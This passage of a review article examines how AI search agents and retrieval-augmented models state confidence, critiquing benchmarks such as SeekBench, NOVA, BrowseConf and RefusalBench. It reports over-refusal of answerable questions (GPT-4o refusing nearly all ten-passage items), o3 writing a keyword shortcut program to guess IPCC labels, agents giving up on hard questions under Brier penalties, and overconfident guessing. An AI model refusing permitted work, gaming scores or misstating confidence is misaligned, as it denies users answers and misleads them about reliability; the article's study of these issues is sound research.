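| Base model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

Some of the paper's figures disagree. The text gives DeepResearcher a calibration error of 0.305, but the table gives 0.309. The table is probably right, because with its value the four trained agents average 0.309, which matches the average reported elsewhere in the paper. The overconfidence figures differ more. One table gives a rate of 35.3% for the trained agents as a group, but the text later reports that they answered overconfidently in 76.5% of runs before reaching sufficient evidence. The two figures may have different denominators, but the paper doesn't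 explain the difference.

Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration. The drop in overconfident answers supports this, but the overall error changes little, and Search-R1 does slightly worse than the untrained model with examples. Search-R1 answers less often when it lacks good evidence, but it also fails to answer more often when it has good evidence.

The overall error is a poor summary because it penalises an agent for every extra search. Suppose an agent finds good evidence at turn 2, searches once more to check it, and answers at turn 4. If the evidence stays good throughout, the agent's choices at turns 2 and 3 count as wrong, so its error is 0.50. Another agent finds only poor evidence in three searches and guesses at turn 4. Only the guess counts as wrong, so its error over the four turns is 0.25, which is a better score than that of the agent that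 checked its answer.

Some of the penalties may also come from the labels. The judge's prompt for rating search results includes the agent's search query but not the original question. In four of the seven question sets, the questions take several steps, such as finding which university a person attended and then when it opened. The judge could rate a page that names the university as clear and sufficient for the query, even though the agent can't yet answer the question. This may help explain why the trained agents answered at no more than about 21% of turns with good evidence, and why only 31.6% of their answers at those turns were correct. With poor evidence, 8.4% were correct.

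The clarity rule covers vague results and results about several people or things with the same name. Passages A, B and C all concern the same university and give exact dates, so the judge could easily label them clear and sufficient even though they disagree. SeekBench also doesn't measure wording, so answering "1816" or "possibly 1816" counts as the same decision.

Shao and colleagues' test deals with parametric knowledge more directly than many tests, since they removed questions that the agents could answer without searching. But they also removed questions on which an agent's guess matched the reference answer but GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and justified its doubt. This makes the accuracy figures cleaner but discards some cases in which an agent should have expressed uncertainty.

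### The IPCC's confidence labels

SeekBench sorts evidence into three states, which are too coarse to determine whether "probably" or "possibly" is the right word. Some scientific bodies publish finer grades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches a confidence level to many of its statements, based on the quality and quantity of the evidence and how much experts agree. An evaluator can hide the confidence level and ask a model to supply it.

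Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, ran this test on 300 statements with the labels "low", "medium", "high" and "very high":

| Test taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three people with a college education but no climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Small model trained on labelled IPCC statements | 53.7% |
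| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 89.3% |

Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to evidence limits performance more than reasoning ability does. Another explanation is that the search returned the answers themselves. The researchers built the dataset by extracting sentences that end with a bracketed confidence label from public IPCC reports. A search for such a sentence could easily return the report, or a page quoting it, with the label attached. They describe no step that blocked these pages.

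The size of the improvement makes copying a plausible explanation. A model trained on thousands of labelled statements reached only 53.7%, so the labels are hard to work out from the sentences alone. Judging the underlying climate research would also be difficult, yet a simple search raised accuracy by more than 40 points. The experiment doesn't establish whether the models copied the labels or judged the evidence. Researchers could find out by recording which pages the models read and repeating the test with the IPCC reports and all copies of their sentences blocked.

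The wording of the statements also gives clues to their labels. When OpenAI's o3 received all 300 statements at once, it eventually wrote a short program that assigned labels based on words in the text, such as "high" for sentences with "very likely" and "low" for those with "unlikely". The program was right 40.7% of the time, more often than the three people. A model can therefore outscore them by relying on the scientists' wording instead of any evidence.

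Longer reasoning without search did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a little, fell to 35.7% with more, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the small early gain could be due to chance.

### Graded medical evidence

With medical reviews, an evaluator can give the model the evidence directly, so the model doesn't have to search for it. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built MedEvidence from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools studies of medical treatments. Cochrane reviewers often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. For example, one review reports that two doses of a cholera vaccine cut cases by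 64% at two years, with moderate certainty, and by 80% at five years, with high certainty.

Each of the 284 questions asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model receives the studies the reviewers used, but not the review, and chooses from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" is correct when the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion.

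The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Across the models, recall was lowest for "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a plausible but more definite answer. Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues also prompted the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence, but the pattern remained.

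They conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. The low recall for "uncertain effect" is good evidence for this. The rise in accuracy with the certainty of the evidence is harder to interpret, because "uncertain effect" is probably the right answer more often when the evidence is weak. The two results may therefore reflect the same failure.

Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.5% of questions when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and on 41.2% when none did. But a study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the review's conclusion from that study alone. A model that gets the right answer from each study separately would tend to get it from all of them together, so the gap partly measures the model's consistency with itself.

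The models also had less information than the reviewers. They received the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts for the rest. An abstract may omit the flaws in a study's design that led the reviewers to lower their grade. But the reviews were published between 2014 and 2024, so the training data of some models may have included their conclusions.

MedEvidence doesn't test whether a model's wording conveys the right degree of certainty. If a review finds with low certainty that a treatment lowers the risk of stroke, the correct option is "lower", and a model gets full credit for stating it without a hedge. The evidence for each question also stays fixed, so differences between grades may come from differences between questions. A better test would combine expert grades with the paired design. It could give a model all the studies from a review, ask again with the strongest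 trials removed, and have experts grade both sets of studies. The grades would then show how much the wording should change, which S alone can't show.

Models may contain more information about the strength of evidence than they express. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Simple linear estimators could recover the evidence grade of a clinical claim from every model's internal activations, but when the models had to state the grade, they did no better than chance. The study balanced its claims so that a high grade didn't simply mean a true claim. The results suggest that some failures to hedge over weak evidence arise when the model puts its answer into words, and that better retrieval alone may not correct them. They don't prove that the models could have stated the right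 grade, because an estimator can find information that a model never uses.

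## What retrieval does to stated confidence

Searching before answering usually makes a model more accurate, but users get the full benefit only if the model's stated confidence changes to match. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether it does, partly because they use different baselines. Some compare search results with no passages, some with a single perfect passage, and some with a different tool.

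### With real search results

In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues had four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters use Wikipedia passages to answer questions and state a confidence from 0% to 100%. Two were ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The other two were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The questions came from StrategyQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts from two pages) and Bamboogle, a set of 150 two-step questions. Each model's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged more than 0.4 over the four sets, and the highest average was 0.58.

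That looks like damage done by retrieval, but the same models did worse without any passages. These are their average ECEs with the same plain prompt:

| Model | No passages | Passages found by matching words | Passages found by vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

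Retrieval improved calibration on average, although on StrategyQA it worsened calibration to varying degrees for three of the four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that related passages help a model recall relevant information and detect gaps in its knowledge. Another possible explanation is that retrieval raised accuracy while confidence stayed high. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right. But AUROC also rose in seven of the eight cases, by up to 0.08, which better accuracy alone wouldn't explain, so the confidence figures probably became a little more informative too.

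### Extra passages beside the right one

The main argument of *NOVA* relies on a different baseline, in which two of the models received a single passage with the right answer. Liu and colleagues then added two more passages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that were both irrelevant, both related but unhelpful, or both false. The figures below are averages over the four question sets and three positions for the correct passage.

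| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | DeepSeek's Llama 8B: ECE | DeepSeek's Llama 8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two related passages | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two false passages | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

False passages did by far the most harm, increasing the error about fivefold on two of the question sets. Liu and colleagues give the increase as 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. These figures are percentage points, not relative increases.

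Adding the false passages hardly changed average confidence, so nearly all of the increase in ECE came from lower accuracy. The models' confidence also no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

The test is also harsh because the model gets two false passages and only one true one. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, the two false passages have to agree, so a model that sides with the majority of its sources will be wrong. ECE was highest on that set for both models, at about 0.58 and 0.63. Judged against the passages the model was given, some confidence in the majority answer is defensible there, even though the answer is false.

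Irrelevant and related passages had a smaller effect. They raised average confidence even though they added nothing to the correct passage beside them. They don't seem to do this without a correct passage. When every passage was irrelevant, Llama's ECE was 0.27 and its AUROC was 0.74, compared with an ECE of 0.54 with no passages. The two ECE figures come from separate experiments that may have used different prompts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When every passage was false, as when a search for the University of Warsaw returns only passage C, Llama's ECE was 0.78.

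### Three rules for unreliable passages

Liu and colleagues turned these results into three rules for how a model f should answer a question q from passages P:

- **Conflict independence.** This is the fallback described earlier: if passages contradict each other, as A to D do, the model should answer as if it had none, so f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅).
- **Noise invariance.** Irrelevant passages should make no difference. The answer and confidence should be the same for passages A, B and D as for A and B.
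- **Parametric fallback.** If no passage helps, the model should again answer as if it had none. This applies when the search returns only passage D.

The second rule is hard to fault, but the first is much more contentious because it discards evidence. Passages A and B agree on 1816 and only C disagrees, which is a reason to prefer 1816 even for a model with no parametric knowledge of the university. Parametric knowledge is also weakest on obscure and recent subjects, where people most need a search. The models' confidence was even less reliable without passages than with them, so a model that followed the first rule exactly would replace one poorly calibrated figure with another.

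Liu and colleagues accept some of this. They describe the rule as a way to calibrate confidence rather than to find the right answer, and they grant that one of the conflicting passages may be correct and that the model's own knowledge may be out of date. They still prefer a cautious default, arguing that a model that picks a source more or less at random and sounds sure will often be wrong.

In explaining the rule, they also allow the model to express high uncertainty instead. This is easier to defend, and it is what happens in their example. A question asks for the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*, and three passages name three different planets. Before training, Llama chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it pointed out the contradiction and gave its answer 10% confidence, so a reader would at least know to check it.

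### Training a model on the rules

To teach the rules, Liu and colleagues had each model write 16 responses to each of 6,000 HotpotQA questions with mixed passages. In each response, the model judged every passage, judged whether the set pointed to one answer, applied the rules, and then gave an answer and a confidence. A program filtered the responses in several steps:

1. It kept those in the right format whose judgments of the passages were correct.
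2. It kept those whose reasoning mentioned the rules.
3. For each question, it chose the response with the lowest Brier score.
4. It kept only the questions that had a surviving response from all four models, and balanced the types of passages.

This left 1,945 examples for training each model. The next table compares the trained models with the originals, using the synthetic passages. Each cell gives average ECE followed by AUROC.

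| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.67 | 0.27 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.34 / 0.72 |

Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half of the reduction in ECE but lowered AUROC for three of the four models. Training improved both ECE and AUROC, and the gains carried over to real retrievers. Average ECE fell by 15 to 19 points there, although it still ranged from 0.19 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by one or two points for three models but fell by about five for Llama, so the paper's statement that the fallback doesn't hurt accuracy isn't true of every model.

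It is less clear that the models learned the first rule. The filter checked the reasoning for words such as "rules" and "Step 4", but didn't compare the answer or confidence with what the model would have given without passages. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning worked much less well, so the reasoning matters. But the benefit could come from judging the passages carefully rather than from falling back on memory when they conflict.

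Choosing the response with the lowest Brier score also favours lucky answers. Suppose a model gets a question right in 4 of its 16 responses. A well-calibrated response would state 25% confidence, but the filter would select a correct one that states 100%. Questions with no correct response offset this, because the filter then selects the response with the lowest confidence. The trained model therefore learns from examples near 0% or 100% confidence, and can only learn intermediate values by averaging over similar questions.

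The training data also leaves out a common danger, which is a search that returns only a false passage such as passage C. Every set of passages that included a false one also included the correct one, so the models always had a contradiction to notice.

### Commercial models with web search

All four of those models are small. A 2026 evaluation of built-in web search covered larger commercial ones, using 783 factual questions whose answers predated the end of their training data. Search raised accuracy for every model, but calibration worsened:

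| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 90.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 74.7% |

The researchers conclude that search makes models systematically overconfident, but this is inconsistent with their figures. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, and GPT-5-mini was wrong only 15.4% of the time. At least 0.12 of its ECE of 0.27 would have to come from underconfidence.

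Claude Sonnet's Brier score of 0.41 with search is even stranger. At 86.8% accuracy, Sonnet would have scored 0.13 if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Wrong answers can add at most 0.13 to the score, so at least 0.28 would have to come from correct answers given with very low confidence.

The accuracy figures also conflict. At an accuracy of 90.7%, GPT-5 would have given 73 wrong answers, but a breakdown of the questions on which it searched lists 131. The same breakdown implies that GPT-5 answered at most 47% of all questions correctly without search, while the reported figure is 75.5%. The data or the calculations probably contain an error, and until somebody corrects it, the ECE figures are poor evidence that search harms calibration in large models.

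### Searching compared with running code

A cleaner way to test for overconfidence is to look only at questions that a model gets wrong whatever tools it has. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, did this with Qwen2.5 3B. The model answered factual questions with and without web search, and mathematics problems with and without a program that runs Python code. In a third condition, the researchers used a version of the model trained to use the tool by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They then averaged the stated confidence on questions that were wrong in all three conditions:

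| Question set | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers and code lowered it, and the differences between the first and last conditions were statistically significant. The questions are the same across each row and every answer is wrong, so differences in accuracy or difficulty cannot explain the changes in confidence.

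The contrast between the two kinds of tool is less certain. With prompting alone, confidence in wrong answers was between 0.90 and 0.92 on all five sets. It fell on mathematics and rose on factual questions because the model started at 0.97 on the first, where it could hardly go higher, and at about 0.87 on the second. The tools' effects diverge clearly only after training, which changes the model as well as its use of the tool. The search agent and the code agent also had different training recipes.

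Every search task was factual and every code task was mathematical, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject either. Xuan and colleagues could have checked this with questions that suit both tools, such as calculations based on published statistics. They also ran this comparison on only one small model.

### Overconfident numbers that still rank answers

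A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still help separate right answers from wrong ones. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two larger open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, as search agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Both were badly overconfident. When DeepSeek stated 90% to 94% confidence, it was right 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did worse. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than twice the model's overall rate.

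Ou and colleagues used this pattern to decide when an agent should try again. The agent starts over if its confidence falls below a threshold, for up to ten attempts. If it never reaches the threshold, it gives its most confident answer. The threshold comes from a separate set of questions, and is the lowest one at which the remaining answers are more accurate than average by a chosen margin. On BrowseComp, the results were:

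| Method | gpt-oss-120b | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Ten answers, weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 | 38.7% | 10 |
| Try again when confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |

Retrying matched or beat voting with at most about half as many attempts, which would be unlikely if the confidence figures were uninformative. On a Chinese version of the test, retrying was about as accurate as voting for both models, again with far fewer attempts.

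The experiment doesn't show that searching caused the overconfidence, because there was no comparison without search. The instructions may have contributed to it by requiring the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to report that they couldn't find one. The experiment also didn't directly test how the models express confidence in words, since they stated a number only because the prompt required one.

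### Why confidence stays high

One explanation is that models treat more text as more support. This fits well with the rise in confidence that Liu and colleagues found when they added irrelevant passages to a correct one. But in the test by Kim and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o was 6 points less confident with only an irrelevant passage than with no passage. Irrelevant passages may therefore raise confidence mainly when at least one other passage already supports an answer.

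Xuan and colleagues think the act of searching also affects confidence. Code that fails usually produces an error message, whereas a search engine almost always returns something, even if it is useless. An agent may then treat having searched as "due diligence" and mistake passages that share words with the question for support. The many SeekBench agents that answered without good evidence would fit this account, but neither study separates the effect of searching from the effect of the text returned. Researchers could do so by giving a model the same passages either as results of its own search or in the prompt, without a search. If the model were more confident after searching, the act itself would have an effect.

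Question difficulty probably matters more than either. With the same retriever and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama's ECE in *NOVA* was 0.21 on StrategyQA and 0.57 on Bamboogle. That difference of 0.36 is more than twice the largest change in average ECE from adding retrieval (0.16). When questions get harder, accuracy drops but confidence mostly doesn't. This would be enough to produce the gaps on BrowseComp even if searching had no effect on confidence.

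Xuan and colleagues held the questions fixed, so difficulty can't explain their results. Search raised confidence in wrong answers by 2 to 5 points with prompting and by 7 to 11 points after training. Most of the overconfidence in search-based systems was probably there before the search, and searching, or being trained to search, may add a moderate amount.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Agents trained only to get answers right have no reason to report doubt, so several groups have added confidence to the reward. The usual method subtracts a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence and λ sets the size of the penalty, the reward is

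R = y − λ(q − y)²

When an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest if the stated confidence q equals p. But the reward also has to encourage looking for the right answer. With λ = 1, an honest agent's average reward is p². Raising its chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, so it has little reason to work on a hard question instead of giving up and stating 0% confidence.

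Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers further apart. A right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), and a wrong one loses β₂q². A right answer thus earns at least 1, even with zero confidence, and a wrong one earns at most 0. If the two weights are equal (β₁ = β₂ = β), a model still maximizes its average reward by stating its true probability of being right, p, which earns p + βp². The same improvement from 0 to 10% then adds at least 0.10 to the average reward. If the weights differ, the model earns more by overstating or understating its confidence.

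Their search agent based on Qwen2.5 3B shows the difference on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Separated rewards | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The middle row shows the best calibration, but the agent achieved it by losing almost half of its correct answers. The separated reward substantially lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. Across three models and three question sets, it lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.42.

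A Brier penalty with λ = 1 doesn't always cause this collapse. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalent reward of 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones. The model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. It may have avoided the collapse because it answered without searching, so it had no search to neglect. In the tests by Xuan and colleagues, the damage also varied with the model and the question set.

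Guo and colleagues also trained a model to mark the points in its reasoning where it was unsure, so that a system could start a search there. Combined with a small classifier that used the model's internal state at the first mark, this raised the share of wrong answers sent to retrieval from 15% before training to 88%. Of the flagged answers, 83% were wrong. A system can use such a signal to decide when to search, but readers need a new estimate, made after retrieval, to judge how far to trust the results.

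### Correcting confidence without training

A developer can also correct a model's stated confidence afterwards, without changing the model. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. On PopQA, without retrieval, this lowered ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. Like Platt scaling, it can't make confidence better at separating wrong answers from right ones. The curve would also need refitting for retrieval, since answers stated at 90% confidence may be right far more often when the passages are good than when they are missing or false. A single curve for all kinds of evidence would have the averaging problem described earlier.

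The paper justifies this approach by arguing that a model trained for a long time on a question set is more likely to memorise facts than to recalibrate itself. Xuan and colleagues found evidence against this: their agents' calibration also improved on a question set the agents had not trained on.

In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use prompts to test whether an answer depends on unreliable evidence. Their system retrieves facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities, and like text-based retrieval systems it is overconfident before correction. The model answers once normally, again after being told to assume that it was wrong because the retrieved material was poor, and a third time after being told that it had used the material badly. Each answer's score starts from its share of the three responses. If the model says 1816, 1816 and 1826, the score for 1816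 starts at 0.67.

Ren and colleagues report better calibration on two question sets, with equal or better accuracy. But with these prompts, a model that readily changes its answer when told it is wrong will look uncertain even about questions it can answer correctly, while one that rarely changes its answer will look certain about its mistakes. And if the only date in the retrieved material is false, all three prompts may well produce it.

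A single confidence score is of little use for a long report. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, split a report into smaller questions and have a search model answer each one with its own confidence. The model produces this confidence through an extra output learned during training and updates it after every step of reasoning, searching or reading. On xBench-DeepSearch, a set of research questions, the model had a normalised ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 to 0.53 for five other models. The 0.02 lead over Claude is small, and it is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include accuracy.

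Yuan and colleagues also test this score against something it isn't meant to measure. They describe it as a judgment of how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion, and explicitly not as the probability that the answer is right, but ECE compares it with that probability. A model that found only passage C could correctly report strong support for 1826 and be penalized for it, while a low score for a true claim with little evidence would count as underconfidence. To test whether the score reflects the strength of the evidence, they would need ratings of that evidence, such as the expert grades used for medical reviews.

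## How refusal, vagueness and constant hedging are scored

If a score penalises confident errors, a system can improve it by judging its evidence better, but also by refusing to answer, hedging every claim or replacing "1816" with "the nineteenth century". The last three give the reader less information, so a good score has to count that loss. Some of the scores described earlier don't count it. A model that hedges every answer equally can reach 0.75 on the main measure of faithful calibration, and hedging everything can also raise its F1 score.

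### When an answer is worth the risk

The simplest remedy gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and minus k for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

p − k(1 − p)

This beats a refusal when

p > k / (1 + k)

A system should answer only if it is more than 50% confident when k = 1, 75% when k = 3, and 90% when k = 9. When k = 0, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

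The penalty decides which policy wins. Consider again the imaginary system that answered 500 questions. It was right 94% of the time when all the passages supported the right answer, 70% when one contradicted it and 60% when none was relevant. These are its total scores if it refuses some kinds of question:

| Policy | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
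| Refuse if no passage is relevant | 340 | 280 | 220 | 160 |
| Answer only if all passages support the answer | 235 | 220 | 205 | 190 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No policy is best at every penalty, so a benchmark should give the model the penalty, k, before it answers. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the model's developers assumed a different penalty.

### The case against right-or-wrong grading

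Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks set k to zero. They compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. When unsure, one says so and never invents an answer, while the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher, so developers who tune their models for such tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues think that a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh this, and that the main benchmarks need new scoring rules. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026).

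*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so when errors aren't penalized, guessing still scores better on average than not answering. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true, but a grader looking for the exact date would give it no credit.

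United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* compares the proposed remedy to older versions of the SAT, which took off marks for wrong answers. On a question with five options, a quarter-point penalty makes a blind guess worth zero on average. Some tests of language models already take off marks for wrong answers, such as the answer-or-pass test by Ghosh and colleagues, which used k = 2.

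The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues also trace some of it to initial training, before anyone tunes the model for tests. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Retrieval can supply many such facts, but a search may find nothing.

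OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. That is true, but abstaining can lose many right answers if the model's confidence doesn't separate them well from its errors. In the earlier calibration example, System A would avoid 16 errors and lose only four right answers by refusing the questions on which it was 50% confident. To avoid its other eight errors, it would have to give up 72 right answers.

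Penalties can also discourage effort, as the Brier penalty did in Xuan and colleagues' tests. With k = 3, a search agent gains nothing by raising its chance of being right from 0 to 70%, because refusing is still the better choice. A penalty that works well in a test may therefore be a poor reward for training.

### RefusalBench

A penalty for errors shows whether refusing pays overall, but not whether the model refused because of a flaw in the evidence. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, test this by taking questions that models can answer and damaging the question or its passages. They have 176 ways of doing so, in six categories:

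- **Ambiguity:** "the company" could mean either of two companies.
- **Contradiction:** the text gives two figures for the same revenue.
- **Missing information:** the text no longer contains the fact.
- **False premise:** the question asks about a division that doesn't exist.
- **Wrong level of detail:** the question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives only two people's salaries.
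- **Opinion:** the question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes.

Each category has three intensities. At low intensity the model should answer despite the problem, but at medium and high intensity it should refuse and choose a code for the reason. Four language models wrote the altered versions, and all four had to approve each one. An expert then checked 180 items from each of the two benchmarks and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items.

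Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows five of them. In each cell, the first figure is for one passage and the second is for ten. The last column is calculated from the reported rates and covers only the unanswerable questions that the model refused.

| Model | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Gave the right reason |
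|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.7% / 94.0% | 62.8% / 89.1% | 54% / 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% / 70.3% | 36.7% / 53.6% | 69% / 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.1% / 53.0% | 32.2% / 26.4% | 82% / 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% / 52.9% | 25.5% / 28.7% | 54% / 53% |
| o4-mini | 78.5% / 52.1% | 17.8% / 32.9% | 66% / 50% |

With ten passages, GPT-4o refused almost every question, and its refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions differed by only 5 points. The difference for Claude Sonnet 4 was 27 points. GPT-4o looks like the best detector of bad evidence only if its refusals of answerable questions are ignored. With one passage, o4-mini had the largest difference of the five models (61 points), even though it caught the fewest unanswerable questions.

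The F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions does not show this. About 70% of the ten-passage questions call for a refusal, so a system that refused every question would have an F1 of 0.82. All nine leading commercial and open models that Muhamed and colleagues compared score lower when F1 is calculated from their reported rates, with GPT-4o the closest at 0.81.

Their main combined score, which averages the quality of answers to answerable questions with the share of unanswerable ones that the model refuses for the right reason, is better. A system that refused all the ten-passage questions and always blamed a false premise, the most common reason, would get 0.17. Of the nine models, GPT-4o got the lowest score, 0.25, and Claude Sonnet 4 got the highest, 0.52. A system that never refused, and answered 90% of the answerable questions well, would get 0.45, about the same as DeepSeek-R1.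 The score therefore penalises constant refusal much more heavily than constant answering.

Asking models to name the reason for a refusal is a harder test than it needs to be, because some of the categories overlap. When a single passage had the wrong level of detail, models chose the correct code only 7.6% of the time on average, and chose "missing information" 82% of the time. But if the question asks for a city's average salary and the text gives only two salaries, the average is also missing. The results for contradictions are more worrying, because models identified 83% of them in a single passage but only 42% among ten passages, where they answered the question anyway 44% of the time.

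RefusalBench also requires a refusal when sources contradict each other. The answer "two sources give 1816, but one gives 1826" would therefore probably count as a failure, although it is close to the ideal answer for *ConflictScore*.

In a separate run on the single-passage questions, the models had to state their confidence. They chose the top level, 90% to 100%, for at least 73% of their responses. At that level, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 40.6% of the time. These accuracy rates are so low that the scoring must count a justified refusal with the wrong code as an error. They therefore probably exaggerate how overconfident the models were about whether to answer.

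Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than a point. Muhamed and colleagues are more hopeful about training. They compared two versions of OLMo, a family of open models, at four sizes. The version trained on preferences between answers averaged only 2.8 points higher in refusal accuracy, and nearly all of that gain came from one size.

### Hedges in long answers

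A refusal withholds the whole answer. If a paragraph has ten facts and one doubtful date, the model should instead hedge the date and state the rest plainly. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty suppression, where the model is reluctant to express doubt, from uncertainty misalignment, where it expresses doubt about the wrong things.

Either is hard to measure with an open request such as "tell me about this film", because each model chooses which facts to mention and can leave out the ones it doesn't know. The same group's benchmark, *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), therefore lists the facts that each answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. It has about 4,000 of these long-answer questions, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and more than 20,000 short-answer questions about the same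 facts.

To find out what a model knows, the researchers ask each short question five times. The fact counts as known if at least one answer is right. They then ask for the long answer, tell the model to express uncertainty wherever it is unsure, and use GPT-4o to label each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main scores are:

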